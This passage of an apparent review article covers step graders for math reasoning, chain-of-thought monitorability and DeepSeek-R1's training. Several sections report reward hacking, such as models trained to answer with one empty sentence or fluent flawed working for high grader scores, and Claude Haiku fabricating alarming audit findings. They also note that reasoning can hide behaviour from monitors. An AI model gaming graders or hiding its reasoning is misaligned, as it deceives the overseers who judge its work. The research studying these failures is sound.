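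Developers who tune graders on this test may therefore end up with graders that judge the answer rather than each step. For four of the graders that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of the selected solutions received their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. The figure for Qwen's own 7-billion-parameter grader was 17.5%.

### Solutions that correct themselves

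Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first mistake, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of supervision then provide the same information about an entirely correct solution, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the position of the first mistake. In their early trials, Zhang and colleagues went further and deleted every step after a mistake from the training data because they thought those steps no longer mattered. This left the grader with no training examples of a mistake being repaired.

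To find out whether this matters, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. They measured how often three published graders judged the solutions correct.

| Grader | No mistakes | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
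| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three graders accepted fewer of the self-correcting solutions. Because every solution in the test had a correct answer, a grader that accepted everything would have scored 1.0. The self-correcting solutions may also have come from harder problems, which could account for some of the drop.

The Qwen grader seems to have held up best partly because it was lenient. In a separate test on 800 solutions by a model that corrects itself, it accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. The Skywork grader accepted just 35% of the correct steps, but 94% of the steps it accepted were correct. The Qwen grader's F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.77. The other results suggest that about 60% of the steps were correct, in which case accepting every step would have given an F1 of about 0.75.

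### Seven models, one grader

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested whether the Qwen grader could guide models as they reasoned. At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations, each ending at a blank line. The grader scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. The test used four ordinary mathematical models and three reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and then with the grader.

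| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36 | 66 → 69 | 24 → 25 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 25 | 40 → 55 | 11 → 16 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 22 | 43 → 52 | 10 → 15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 19 | 36 → 48 | 11 → 20 |
| *Reasoning:* R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 42 | 54 → 49 | 15 → 14 |
| *Reasoning:* Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48 | 74 → 73 | 34 → 30 |
| *Reasoning:* GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46 | 72 → 70 | 15 → 14 |

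The grader improved all 12 results for the ordinary models and lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models, though most of these losses are small. On MATH500, chance alone could produce differences of about 3 points if each figure comes from a single run. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the grader doesn't help reasoning models than that it harms them.

The exception is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, even though its four unguided attempts included a right answer on only 32% of the problems. This gain offsets all eight losses, so the reasoning models' average change is about zero. Dontsov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the grader consistently failed to help these models.

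Without guidance, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 54% of MATH500 here, but DeepSeek reported 89.1% for the same model. The paper doesn't explain its low unguided scores. If the researchers cut off long solutions, for instance, the grader might have changed the results by making solutions longer or shorter.

Skill alone doesn't explain which models benefited. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more MATH500 problems unaided than R1-Distill-Llama-8B (66% against 54%), yet the grader helped it and made the reasoning model worse. Among the ordinary models, the most skilled gained the least on MATH500, but the difference between ordinary and reasoning models seems to depend more on how they write. The grader also helped DeepSeekMath-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning but did not write a separate chain of thought before its solution. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the thinking style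 makes the difference, not reinforcement learning itself.

Selecting one step at a time may have added to the problem. A grader that sees a complete solution can account for a later correction, but stepwise selection discards a low-scoring step before the model can build on it. The grader may score a useful but tentative idea below a confident restatement of what is already known. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing after each step also raised the error rate by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with choosing among whole solutions. Their model wasn't a reasoning model, so the method can have drawbacks whatever the model's reasoning style.

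### Formatting or mathematics

Dontsov and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the grader, a neural network that processes text in a series of layers. They trained a simple predictor on each layer's activity to see how early the final score could be predicted. For ordinary solutions, predictions from the early layers were almost useless, and they improved mainly in the second half of the network. For solutions from reasoning models, the predictor trained on the second layer could explain more than 60% of the variation in scores. They infer that the grader was reacting to superficial features of the text, since early layers usually do little analysis of meaning.

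They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Out of 32,768 features in one layer, they identified 50 that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text. Ten of these responded to mathematical content or to the structure of a mathematical argument. The other 40 responded to things like spacing, special characters and punctuation.

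The 80% figure doesn't mean that the grader bases most of its judgement on formatting. The researchers selected the 50 features because they distinguish one group's text from the other's, and formatting is an obvious difference between the groups. To show that these features caused the bad choices, they would have had to switch them off and check whether the grader chose better steps. They also studied only one grader and didn't have access to all of its training data.

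Still, other work supports the idea that graders struggle with unfamiliar text. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a known problem in which larger searches reach unfamiliar lines of reasoning that a step grader wrongly scores highly. Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage with more solutions, but their graders were trained on solutions from the same model that produced the ones they were choosing among. Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps*, note that step scores often fail to track whether the final answer is correct.

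*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that talk of checking and correcting isn't enough to confuse a grader. The paper used GPT-4o to insert errors into 2,995 solutions that followed a fixed structure. The Qwen grader had the best overall score of the dedicated step graders (68.0), and it detected failed corrections (67.4) better than redundant parts of a plan (51.6). The solutions were much tidier than a reasoning model's usual working, so graders' difficulty with that working may come from its untidiness.

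### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

DeepSeek tried step graders while developing R1, and the R1 report lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned grader will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that step graders can help rank finished solutions or guide a search, but judged that they weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

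DeepSeek published no figures for these attempts, but later work supports each reason. Dontsov and colleagues divided solutions at blank lines, which is a common practice. Yang and colleagues say this can split one thought across several steps, and they had to fine-tune a model to mark its own steps before they could label those steps.

They also showed that automatic labels can be unreliable. When they used two different models to continue the same 1,000 solutions, the labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps this way took about 23,000 hours on A100 chips. *Reward Under Attack* reports models that exploited step scoring, earning nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

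### Graders built for self-correction

The graders may have failed because developers trained them on the wrong solutions, not because judging steps is a bad idea. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a grader on 1.7 million samples. A reasoning model labeled the samples using the rules described earlier, giving credit for repaired errors.

On individual steps in solutions by a self-correcting 7-billion-parameter model, the new grader had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the next best grader. It accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct, so it was less lenient than the Qwen grader and less strict than Skywork's.

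The improvement in answers was smaller. When choosing among 64 solutions, the new grader picked a right one for 81.6% of the MATH500 problems, against 77.8% for the next best grader, a difference of 19 problems. On AIME 2024's 30 problems, it picked a right solution for eight, the same as the MathShepherd grader. Yang and colleagues scored every solution by the score of its last step. This suited their labels, but Zhang and colleagues had found that the product or the minimum of the step scores worked slightly better for graders trained to judge individual steps.

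These results partly support the reply, because labels that give credit for repairs led to better judgements of self-correcting solutions. But the main comparison ranks graders against one another and doesn't include a majority vote, so it doesn't show whether the new grader would beat that baseline, as the Qwen grader failed to do with reasoning models. The model that wrote the solutions had also learned its style from only about 2,000 long examples.

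Another approach is to let the grader reason. Zheng and colleagues describe generative graders, which write a critique of a step before scoring it. General-purpose models can do something similar when prompted. In the test by Li, Yu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.3 at detecting failed corrections, about 11 points more than the Qwen grader. Such a critic can trace a correction in writing, but grading a long solution this way takes more computation.

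At least one new grader is trained without allowing for self-correction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* infers step labels from final answers by assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. That assumption fails when a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, unless the retracted steps are removed first.

### Crediting the correct part of a failed attempt

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the grader during reinforcement learning only on attempts that fail to reach the right answer. The grader finds the first mistake, and the steps before it get partial credit. An attempt that reaches the right answer gets full credit, even if the model made a mistake along the way and corrected it.

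Failed attempts often start well. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct opening made up 34% of the attempt on average. Liu and colleagues also looked at 30 contest problems that a model had tried 32 times each. For eight problems on which every attempt had failed, the model found the right answer at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. Some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening.

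The method changes the score of each token. In its simplest form, every token of a successful attempt gets 1, every token in the correct opening of a failed attempt gets α (a number between 0 and 1), and every other token gets 0. The update then compares each token's score with the average for the group of attempts.

Suppose that four attempts all fail and α is 0.4. In two of them the first half is correct, and in the other two the first step is wrong. The attempts average 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the group average is 0.1. The tokens in the correct openings get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and become more likely, while all the others get −0.1 and become less likely. With outcome supervision, the model would have learned nothing from these attempts, which is the problem Ran and colleagues had with missing formulas.

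Partial credit could hurt a model that usually succeeds. If six of eight attempts are right, the group average is at least 0.75. The correct opening of a failed attempt earns at most 0.4, so its value would be at most 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35, and the update would discourage sound steps. Liu and colleagues prevent this by never letting the value fall below zero for an opening the grader judges correct, and they found that this worked better for relatively capable models.

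For an idealised problem with H steps and very few correct paths, learning from outcomes alone provably needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H, ignoring logarithmic factors. At 20 steps, 2ᴴ/H is about 52,000. With partial credit for correct openings, the number of samples grows no faster than H. This result depends on recognising correct openings, which real graders do imperfectly.

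In experiments, the method did better than outcome supervision and earlier ways of using step graders, both on single attempts and when any one success in several attempts counted as solving the problem. The models were two base versions of Qwen3 and a third with thinking switched off, so the experiments didn't include the long, self-correcting solutions on which graders had failed. Stopping at the first mistake could again waste good work in such solutions, because a model that corrects an early mistake and fails much later for an unrelated reason gets no credit for the correction or the sound steps after it.

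## Models trained to please a step grader

If step scores are the only reward, a model can raise them by reasoning better or just by writing whatever scores highly. In an experiment in *Reward Under Attack*, a small model complied only superficially, and its scores rose steeply while it solved almost none of the problems. Liu and colleagues' method also rewards right answers, which always earn more than a failed attempt can get from the grader.

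### High scores and almost no right answers

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a 30-problem math competition for strong secondary-school students. They used reinforcement learning with a step grader's score as the only reward, so correct answers earned nothing extra. They tracked accuracy separately and tried two graders.

| | Skywork grader (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen grader (7 billion) |
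|---|---|---|
| What a step's score estimates | Chance that the solution will succeed | Whether the step is correct |
| Score for the whole solution | Last step | Lowest step |
| Average score during training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Problems solved | 3–4% at best | Fell to 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One empty sentence |

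An accuracy of 3–4% means solving about one problem in 30. The paper's abstract reports scores above 0.9, but the detailed results support this only for the Qwen grader.

### Separating style from substance

If a model's score rises while its accuracy stays flat, it may have learned only style, or it may have reasoned better and still failed because the problems were so hard. To check, the researchers took solutions that the Skywork-trained model wrote for AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. In their example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together". Rewording should lower the score if the model had earned it through favoured phrases, but not if it had earned it through better reasoning.

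The original model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. After rewording, the trained model's solutions scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

Rewording doesn't usually have this effect. On ordinary solutions, it lowered the Skywork score by only 0.02 on average, although that test used a larger version of the grader. Testing a grader only on ordinary solutions can miss its sensitivity to wording, because those solutions contain few of the phrases that training later makes common.

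The other 57% of the gain isn't necessarily due to better reasoning. Rewording a solution largely preserves its length and the order of its argument, which may also affect the grader's score. Accuracy barely changed during training, so the mathematics probably didn't improve much.

### Elaborate working or an empty sentence

With the Qwen grader, the model ended up answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes for the grader to penalize.

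Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step made this worse. Adding a step can never raise the lowest score, and any step that makes a mathematical claim might lower it, so the safest solution under this rule is a single step that makes no claim.

The Skywork grader estimates whether a solution will succeed, so just an opening sentence shouldn't score well on a hard problem. To score well, the model had to write text that looked like progress, and it learned to write long, fluent solutions with flawed reasoning. The graders also differ in size and training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the scoring rules.

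Another test helps explain why the Qwen grader accepted a sentence that would fit any problem. When the researchers deleted the question and left only the solution, Qwen's score fell by just 0.07 on average, compared with 0.20 for the Skywork grader. The evidence is less clear for solutions paired with a different question. According to the paper's text, Skywork strongly penalised these and Qwen mostly didn't, but the summary table gives average falls of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

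### Why training finds a grader's mistakes

A step grader's score is a proxy for good reasoning. On solutions like those the grader learned from, a high score usually goes with good reasoning, which is why graders can help choose among finished solutions. But training a model on these scores shifts its solutions towards high-scoring text, including text that the grader scores too highly. The researchers call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

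The problems were so hard that this model had few other ways to improve its score. Suppose four attempts all fail and score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their average is 0.15, so the update makes the fourth more likely, even though its answer is also wrong. It may have scored higher because it started well or because it sounded more confident. Under outcome supervision, the model would have learned nothing from these attempts, but it also wouldn't have been rewarded for sounding confident.

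Graders are especially easy to exploit when they give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues call this over-crediting in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and trace it partly to the training data. In the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A grader could therefore agree with most of the labels by accepting every step. The table shows how five graders did on PRMBench, a test of step grading.

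| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The Qwen grader accepted more than two thirds of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues say existing graders consistently give too much credit, but GenPRM rejected almost half of the correct steps.

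Training can turn a small scoring error into a large change in behaviour. Many forms of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the best policy gives a possible next step y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability, r(y) is the grader's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes a sound step five times as often as a plausible false one. The grader gives the sound step 0.7 and the false one 0.9, and β is 0.1. The false step's odds relative to the sound one rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The model now writes the false step about 1.5 times as often as the sound one.

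Over-crediting also limits how much a grader can help choose among finished solutions. If p is the share of sound solutions, a the share of flawed ones the grader accepts and m the share of sound ones it rejects, then the chance that an accepted solution is sound is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a].

Writing more solutions doesn't raise the limit that the grader's errors put on the search's success. If a fifth of the solutions are sound, and we assume the Qwen grader's error rates on steps also apply to whole solutions, that limit is about 26%. Agrawal and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting solutions only slows the search, while wrongly accepting them limits its success. Strictly, that holds only if the grader never accepts a flawed solution. Otherwise, rejecting sound solutions also lowers the limit.

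### A grader trained on comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen grader to compare steps instead of judging each one separately. Each training pair has a correct and a wrong next step after the same opening, and the grader learns to score the correct one higher. After retraining, it accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. In the selection example above, the limit would rise from 26% to about 32%.

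They then used each version of the grader to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model trained with the new grader scored higher on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly higher on MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but slightly lower on olympiad problems. Both models scored zero on AIME. The paper doesn't give the model's scores before training, so we can compare the graders but can't tell whether training with either one improved the model.

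The new grader may also discourage shortcuts. To get more training pairs, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and labelled them as wrong next steps. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation gives the root before the intermediate algebra. The step may be true, but the grader learns to mark it down because it comes too early. A weak model that skips the algebra may be guessing, but a strong one may not need to write it out, so for the strong model the grader enforces a procedure as well as checking for mistakes.

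### Would stronger models do the same?

Both training experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model can raise its score by solving the problem, so it has less need to exploit the grader. If some of its attempts succeed and others fail, even an imperfect grader may score the successful ones higher.

But this advantage shrinks as the model gets better. If a model solves a problem on 95% of independent attempts, all eight attempts in a group succeed about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). When all eight succeed, their scores can differ only because of the working. A poor grader would then favour solutions in a familiar style rather than those without faulty steps. This is a concern because, in the earlier findings, the Qwen grader seemed to react to superficial features of reasoning models' text.

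Capable models can learn to satisfy a judge without doing the work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. Haiku exploited both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. These scores covered whole investigations, so the experiment doesn't directly test step grading.

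The reward became more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target instead of scoring each one separately. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep false alarms low. Haiku eventually matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure. So a capable model can improve under a learned judge, but it matters how the judge evaluates the model's work.

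Stronger models may also find it easier to produce a required style without changing how they reach the answer. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Neither result shows that a model will use these abilities to satisfy a grader.

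### Adding a check on the answer

*Reward Under Attack* recommends combining step scores with a check on the answer but doesn't test the combination. A simple version would be

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, plus 0.2 × the step score.

An empty sentence could earn at most 0.2, so the model would do better to solve the problem if it can. But if all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, they differ only in their step scores, and the model can still learn to please the grader. The check therefore helps most on problems that the model sometimes solves.

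The method by Liu and colleagues avoids half of this problem by using the grader only on failed attempts. This suits models that usually succeed, because the grader can't push their correct solutions towards a preferred style. A grader that gives too much credit could still reward fluent mistakes in failed attempts, though the method's gains suggest that this risk can be worth taking.

Checking the answer also doesn't protect qualities of the reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with a reward for brevity that applied only to right answers. After 200 updates, its average chain of thought on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 71 sentences to 24. A judge model rated the reasoning for legibility and coverage, using the scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure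 Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also review research that suggests pressure on what the reasoning says can remove mention of a behaviour faster than it removes the behaviour.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Developers could instead reward a measurable relation between the reasoning and the output, without specifying a style. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proposed rewarding reasoning for how much information it provides about the output beyond what the question already provides, a quantity called conditional mutual information.

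To estimate it, they have the model write several attempts at the same question. For each attempt, they compare how likely its output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning in the group. For an output o of L tokens, with question x and reasoning z, the reward is

(1/L) · [ln P(o | x, z) − ln(average of P(o | x, zₖ) over the group)].

Suppose one of four attempts at the baker's problem ends in 8, and the probability of that output given the attempt's own reasoning is 0.9. The other three attempts reason towards different answers, and the probability of 8 given each one's reasoning is 0.1. The average across all four is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four attempts had consisted of the same empty sentence, the output would have been equally probable given each of them, and the reward would have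 been zero.

The reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is right. An argument that leads firmly to a wrong answer can earn as much as one that leads to the right answer. Sound reasoning can also earn almost nothing if every attempt leads to the same output.

A high reward also doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn what they need to know. A model's reasoning about a computer program might closely predict the code without revealing that it works only on the test cases. Anwar and colleagues prove that carrying some information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help anyone predict a property of that output. A model could even earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning in advance. The researchers didn't see this happen, and suggest this is partly because the output isn't fully determined while the model is still reasoning.

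*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the idea into a separate training stage that uses no answer check, human labels or monitor feedback. The objective gives the top quarter of attempts in each group the same reward, so training concentrates on the less informative reasoning. The objective also limits how far the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning can move from the original model's outputs. This limit penalizes the model for developing a private code in which familiar words predict a different output.

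The researchers tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model whose chain of thought they had not deliberately degraded. Two other models read the question and part of the reasoning, then predicted whether the response would be safe. The table gives results before and after the training. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on safe responses and one on unsafe responses, so guessing would score 50%.

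| Test | Unsafe responses | Balanced accuracy, GPT-4.1-nano | Balanced accuracy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

Predictions improved on all three tests, including SORRY-Bench, where the share of unsafe responses hardly changed. Even in the best result, many predictions were wrong.

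There is weaker evidence that the reasoning had more influence on the answer. The researchers counted a passage as consequential if adding it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. But the 95% intervals overlap heavily (34.8 to 49.0 and 38.4 to 52.5), and the average chain grew from 71 sentences to 115, which gave it more chances to contain a consequential passage. On a test of ethical judgements, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning roughly doubled in length, and the density of consequential passages fell.

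The main results for these ordinary models don't include task accuracy, so they don't show whether more informative reasoning lowers it. When the researchers applied the method to the model they had trained to be brief, accuracy held steady or improved on two tests. On GPQA Diamond, that model regained 56% of what it had lost in its reasoning rating and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

Some of the benefit may come without rewarding the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, though the gains may be smaller with longer contexts and are negligible when the training tasks are too hard. The tests of the informativeness reward on ordinary models compared each model with its original version. A comparison with a copy rewarded only for right answers would show how much the extra reward adds.

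## DeepSeek-R1: free reasoning, then readable reasoning

In 2025, DeepSeek published two reasoning models built on the same base model. It trained R1-Zero with almost no rules about how to reason, and trained R1 to reason in a way that users could read. The two models are the closest thing to a large-scale comparison of free and shaped reasoning. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on one mathematics competition and clearly lower on another. But DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so smaller, controlled experiments give better evidence of how much requiring a form of reasoning hurts performance.

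### Rewards for a right answer and for tags

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the later version of the research published in *Nature*, describe how R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt asked it to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

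reward = accuracy + format.

For accuracy, a program compared the model's answer with a known one or ran its code against test cases. The format part rewarded the model for using the tags. DeepSeek used no learned grader for these tasks because it had found that models exploit such graders. R1-Zero therefore had a required form, but the tags only marked where the reasoning began and ended, without limiting what the model wrote in between.

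DeepSeek also skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations because it hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried during reinforcement learning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn to do either.

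In an earlier parallel from the board game Go, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compared two neural networks. One was trained to predict expert players' moves. The other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and seeing who won. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Go players can tell who won without knowing why a program chose its moves, but someone using a language model may need to follow its reasoning to know whether to trust the answer.

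Over 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after about 8,000 updates, although nobody had shown the model solutions that used it.

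However, the base model had already seen a lot of human reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its training text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from other reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version. So the method can work without examples from other reasoning models, though this much smaller model scored much lower than DeepSeek's.

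R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues attribute the switching to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage switching, because a correct answer received the same reward however many languages the model used. R1-Zero also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and its final write-up contained only the answer.

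### Four stages of shaping

DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand readable demonstrations, most of them made from R1-Zero's own solutions. It sampled several solutions per problem and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote more, using these as examples. It also translated any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. People then checked the results. The demonstrations therefore combined R1-Zero's own reasoning with a style that people had chosen.

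*DeepSeek-R1* calls the motivation for this style "primarily product-driven" and explains that users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no first-person pronoun. DeepSeek warns that this style may earn "unwarranted trust". It makes the model sound more like a person thinking without making errors in its reasoning easier to find.

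DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 Base on these demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then had the resulting model solve many problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions, after removing those whose reasoning had mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3 Base again on all of it.

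A final round of reinforcement learning combined answer checks and the language reward with scores from models trained to rate helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final write-up, which DeepSeek says was meant to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. When it had trained with them for longer, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

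### The language reward and its cost

The language reward is the share of the words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words).

DeepSeek added this language score directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 words in an otherwise English chain of thought are Chinese, so it scores 0.94 for language. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a right answer with this reasoning scores 1.94 in total, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English scores 1.00. Getting the answer right therefore still adds much more to the reward than avoiding those Chinese words.

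The reward can matter far more on problems that the model always solves. DeepSeek's training algorithm compares each attempt with its group's average, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The table uses invented groups of four attempts.

| Group | Rewards | Weights in the update |
|---|---|---|
| All right, two of them with 6% foreign words | 2.00, 2.00, 1.94, 1.94 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
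| Two right and two wrong, all in one language | 2.00, 2.00, 1.00, 1.00 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In these groups, the update penalizes a few foreign words as heavily as a wrong answer. But when attempts differ in both correctness and language, correctness affects the update far more. This could limit the loss of accuracy, because language determines the update mainly on problems the model can already solve.

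DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language mixing in the model's reasoning gradually increased without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was comparable either way, while accuracy on programming problems was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this drop in exchange for more readable output. The supplement shows these results only as curves, without final figures, and DeepSeek reports no such test on R1 itself.

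The languages involved may also have kept the loss in performance small. All the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, the two languages the base model knew best, so the reward for staying in one language seldom pushed the model to reason in a language it used poorly.

### Scores after each stage

Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The table gives percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which measures performance in programming contests. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition for secondary schools, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

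| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | After further fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
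| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 Base, not R1-Zero, on the readable demonstrations. The second column therefore shows a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, and the fall on AIME from 77.9% to 59.0% doesn't show that the demonstrations damaged a good reasoner. V3 Base had scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, so a few thousand demonstrations produced most of the improvement that took R1-Zero thousands of updates. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of demonstrations.

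The third column makes a fairer comparison, because by then both models had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The shaped model was 3.9 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and 14.2 behind on CNMO, level with it on MATH-500, and 13.5 ahead on LiveCodeBench. It also led on LiveCodeBench's hard problems, solving 30.4% to R1-Zero's 17.1%. Its lead in programming suggests that making the reasoning readable did not simply make the model worse at reasoning in general.

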